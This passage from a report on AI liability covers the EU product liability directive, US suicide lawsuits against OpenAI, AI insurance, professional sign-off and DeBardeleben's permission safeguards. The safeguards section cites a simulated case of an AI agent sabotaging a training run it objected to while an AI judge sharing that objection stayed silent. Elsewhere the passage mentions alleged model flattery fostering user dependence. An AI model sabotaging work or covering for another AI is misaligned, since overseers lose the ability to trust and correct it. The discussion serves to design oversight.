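| Injury after following a chatbot's wrong medical advice | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the directive counts software as a product but not information. An injured patient could argue that software which gives dangerous medical advice lacks the safety people expect. The provider could reply that the advice was information, like the text of an e-book, and so falls outside the directive. People may still be able to claim under other national laws for losses the directive does not cover.

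Several rules make it easier for injured people to win. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume what the claimant has shown to be likely, though the provider can rebut this. These rules strengthen the deterrent by raising the share of losses that providers can expect to pay. People also have more time to claim for injuries whose symptoms emerge slowly. Claims normally expire after ten years, but these expire after 25, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

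Providers can still defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. However, the directive's preamble says that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A court can also reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. This resembles the refund that depends on checking, so its effect will depend on how much checking courts expect of ordinary users.

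The EU's product liability rules apply only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and they will arrive unevenly because each country has to write them into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

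The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. Supporters of new rules compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer would have to pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

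### US lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths

US courts are deciding similar questions in cases about people who died. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. They allege that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

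OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Causation is hard to establish because some people who die after using a chatbot during a crisis would have died anyway. A provider could still be at fault for making a death more likely, but a family has to prove this about one person, and nobody can observe what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

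A San Francisco judge brought 13 such cases together in early 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court did not approve their lead lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a related federal case about a murder-suicide, a judge declined to make the claimants wait for the state courts and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reports. Newer suits include one that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in October over a 15-year-old's death. In another, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce her seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

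Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also cite the flattery of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. If the states win, the suits could make it costly for providers to encourage unwarranted trust in their systems, whether or not a particular user can prove a loss.

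### Insurance

Insurance ensures that a company can pay for errors it is liable for, but it can also remove the company's incentive to prevent them. In the refund example, a provider that insured all its refunds for a fixed premium would gain nothing by spending $3 per task on a better system. Users would still stop checking, and the total cost would be $10 per task. The insurer could preserve the incentive with a deductible of at least $375 per error. The better system prevents 0.8 errors per 100 tasks, so at that deductible it would save the provider $3 per task, enough to cover its cost. The insurer could also test the system and charge less for a safer one.

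Some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors. The Financial Times's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) describes a policy from the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools cause losses. It pays only if a system performs worse than the insurer expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If a chatbot had always been 85% accurate, the company would have to bear the losses from these foreseeable errors itself, however many customers were misled.

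Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. A business's ordinary policy may therefore not cover its chatbot. Reed Smith advises companies to compare their policies with the new EU rules, particularly on software, lost data and psychological injury.

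Insurers have reason to be wary of covering AI errors because many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will hardly ever see more than 130. If all the businesses use one model and a single fault would affect them all, there is a 1% chance of 10,000 claims at once. The average cost is $100 million either way, but in the second case the insurer could owe $10 billion.

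### Professionals who sign off

When a professional must approve an AI system's work, someone with a licence and a reputation to lose checks it before it reaches the user. This helps only if the professional can detect the errors. If a reviewer has ten seconds per case, or cannot see the data behind a recommendation, being careful hardly reduces the chance of error, so even a large penalty gives the reviewer little reason to be careful.

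The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, which years of automation had given them little chance to practise. They still received much of the blame.

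A moral crumple zone can also mislead users, who may trust a system more because a named person has approved its work. The provider has less reason to improve the system if the reviewer takes the blame for its errors.

Making people feel responsible may not be enough to make them intervene. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility when operating the vehicle. But their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control in an emergency, and those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of what was happening. The study measured intentions, so drivers may act differently in a real emergency.

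Utah is trying a form of sign-off that gives the physician real control at first. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

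Loosening the review in stages makes sense because evidence accumulates gradually, but 100 patients are too few to reveal uncommon errors. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician recognised every error, there would still be a 37% chance of finding none among the first 100. By the 500th patient that chance would be below 1%, but if only 0.2% of prescriptions were wrong, it would still be 37%.

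In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient. In later stages, the physician can only correct it afterwards, which may be enough for acne treatments but would be too late for a drug that could do serious harm within hours. The weekly sample could still show whether the system had become less reliable, as long as the physician has time to examine each case properly.

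### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

DeBardeleben recommends giving an AI agent only the tools its task requires and letting it try changes in a disposable copy first. Someone or something other than the agent should approve sensitive actions, and the agent should not act when its authority is unclear. Operators should keep records that nobody can alter and prefer actions they can undo. The agent rescuing a failed physics simulation could then propose a looser tolerance, but a reviewer who cared about the scientific result would decide whether to allow it.

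Making errors reversible can be cheaper than preventing them. In the refund example, suppose a backup costs $0.50 per task and reduces the loss from each error from $1,000 to $100. Errors then cost an average of $1 per task, bringing the total to $1.50 without any checking, improvement or refund. This works even if the user never thinks about what the system has to lose. But a backup can't undo a password leak or a payment to a stranger, so irreversible actions still need approval.

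Separate approval depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the agent. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful actions will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones. DeBardeleben cites a simulated case from Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge did not report the sabotage because it shared the objection. He suggests combining reviewers with different models, information and goals, but accepts that they could still all fail together.

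These safeguards also take time, and DeBardeleben concedes that a system that blocks uncertain actions will sometimes be annoying. He thinks the level of control should depend on the possible harm and how easily people can reverse it, so a program that only summarises records needs little control. He bases his argument on experience with other high-reliability systems and on reasoning about AI agents, and does not measure how much the safeguards reduce errors.

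### Evidence that remedies reduce errors

There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies makes AI systems more accurate or users' trust better matched to that accuracy. Court sanctions against lawyers are the closest real test, and they have had no clear effect on invented citations. Therabot's supervisors corrected some of its replies, but the trial had no unsupervised group for comparison.

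Lawsuits may already influence providers. On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and helps users reach emergency services. But the company may have planned those changes earlier, or acted because of the publicity rather than the prospect of paying damages.

Research on car accidents gives some reason to expect liability to matter, though its results conflict. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that traffic deaths rose when US states reduced drivers' liability for accidents, and that wider insurance also increased them. An earlier RAND study by David Loughran found that reduced liability had no significant effect on accidents. Unlike AI providers, drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them another reason to take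 care.

The EU's new rules could provide better evidence on whether liability makes providers more careful. The directive covers injuries but not purely financial losses, so if liability has this effect, dangerous errors should become rarer faster than costly financial ones in the same systems. Comparing these types of error would be more useful than comparing countries, which may reveal little because providers often sell the same model throughout Europe. Researchers would have to start measuring both types before the rules take effect and allow for other pressures on providers, such as the US lawsuits, which also concentrate on physical harm.
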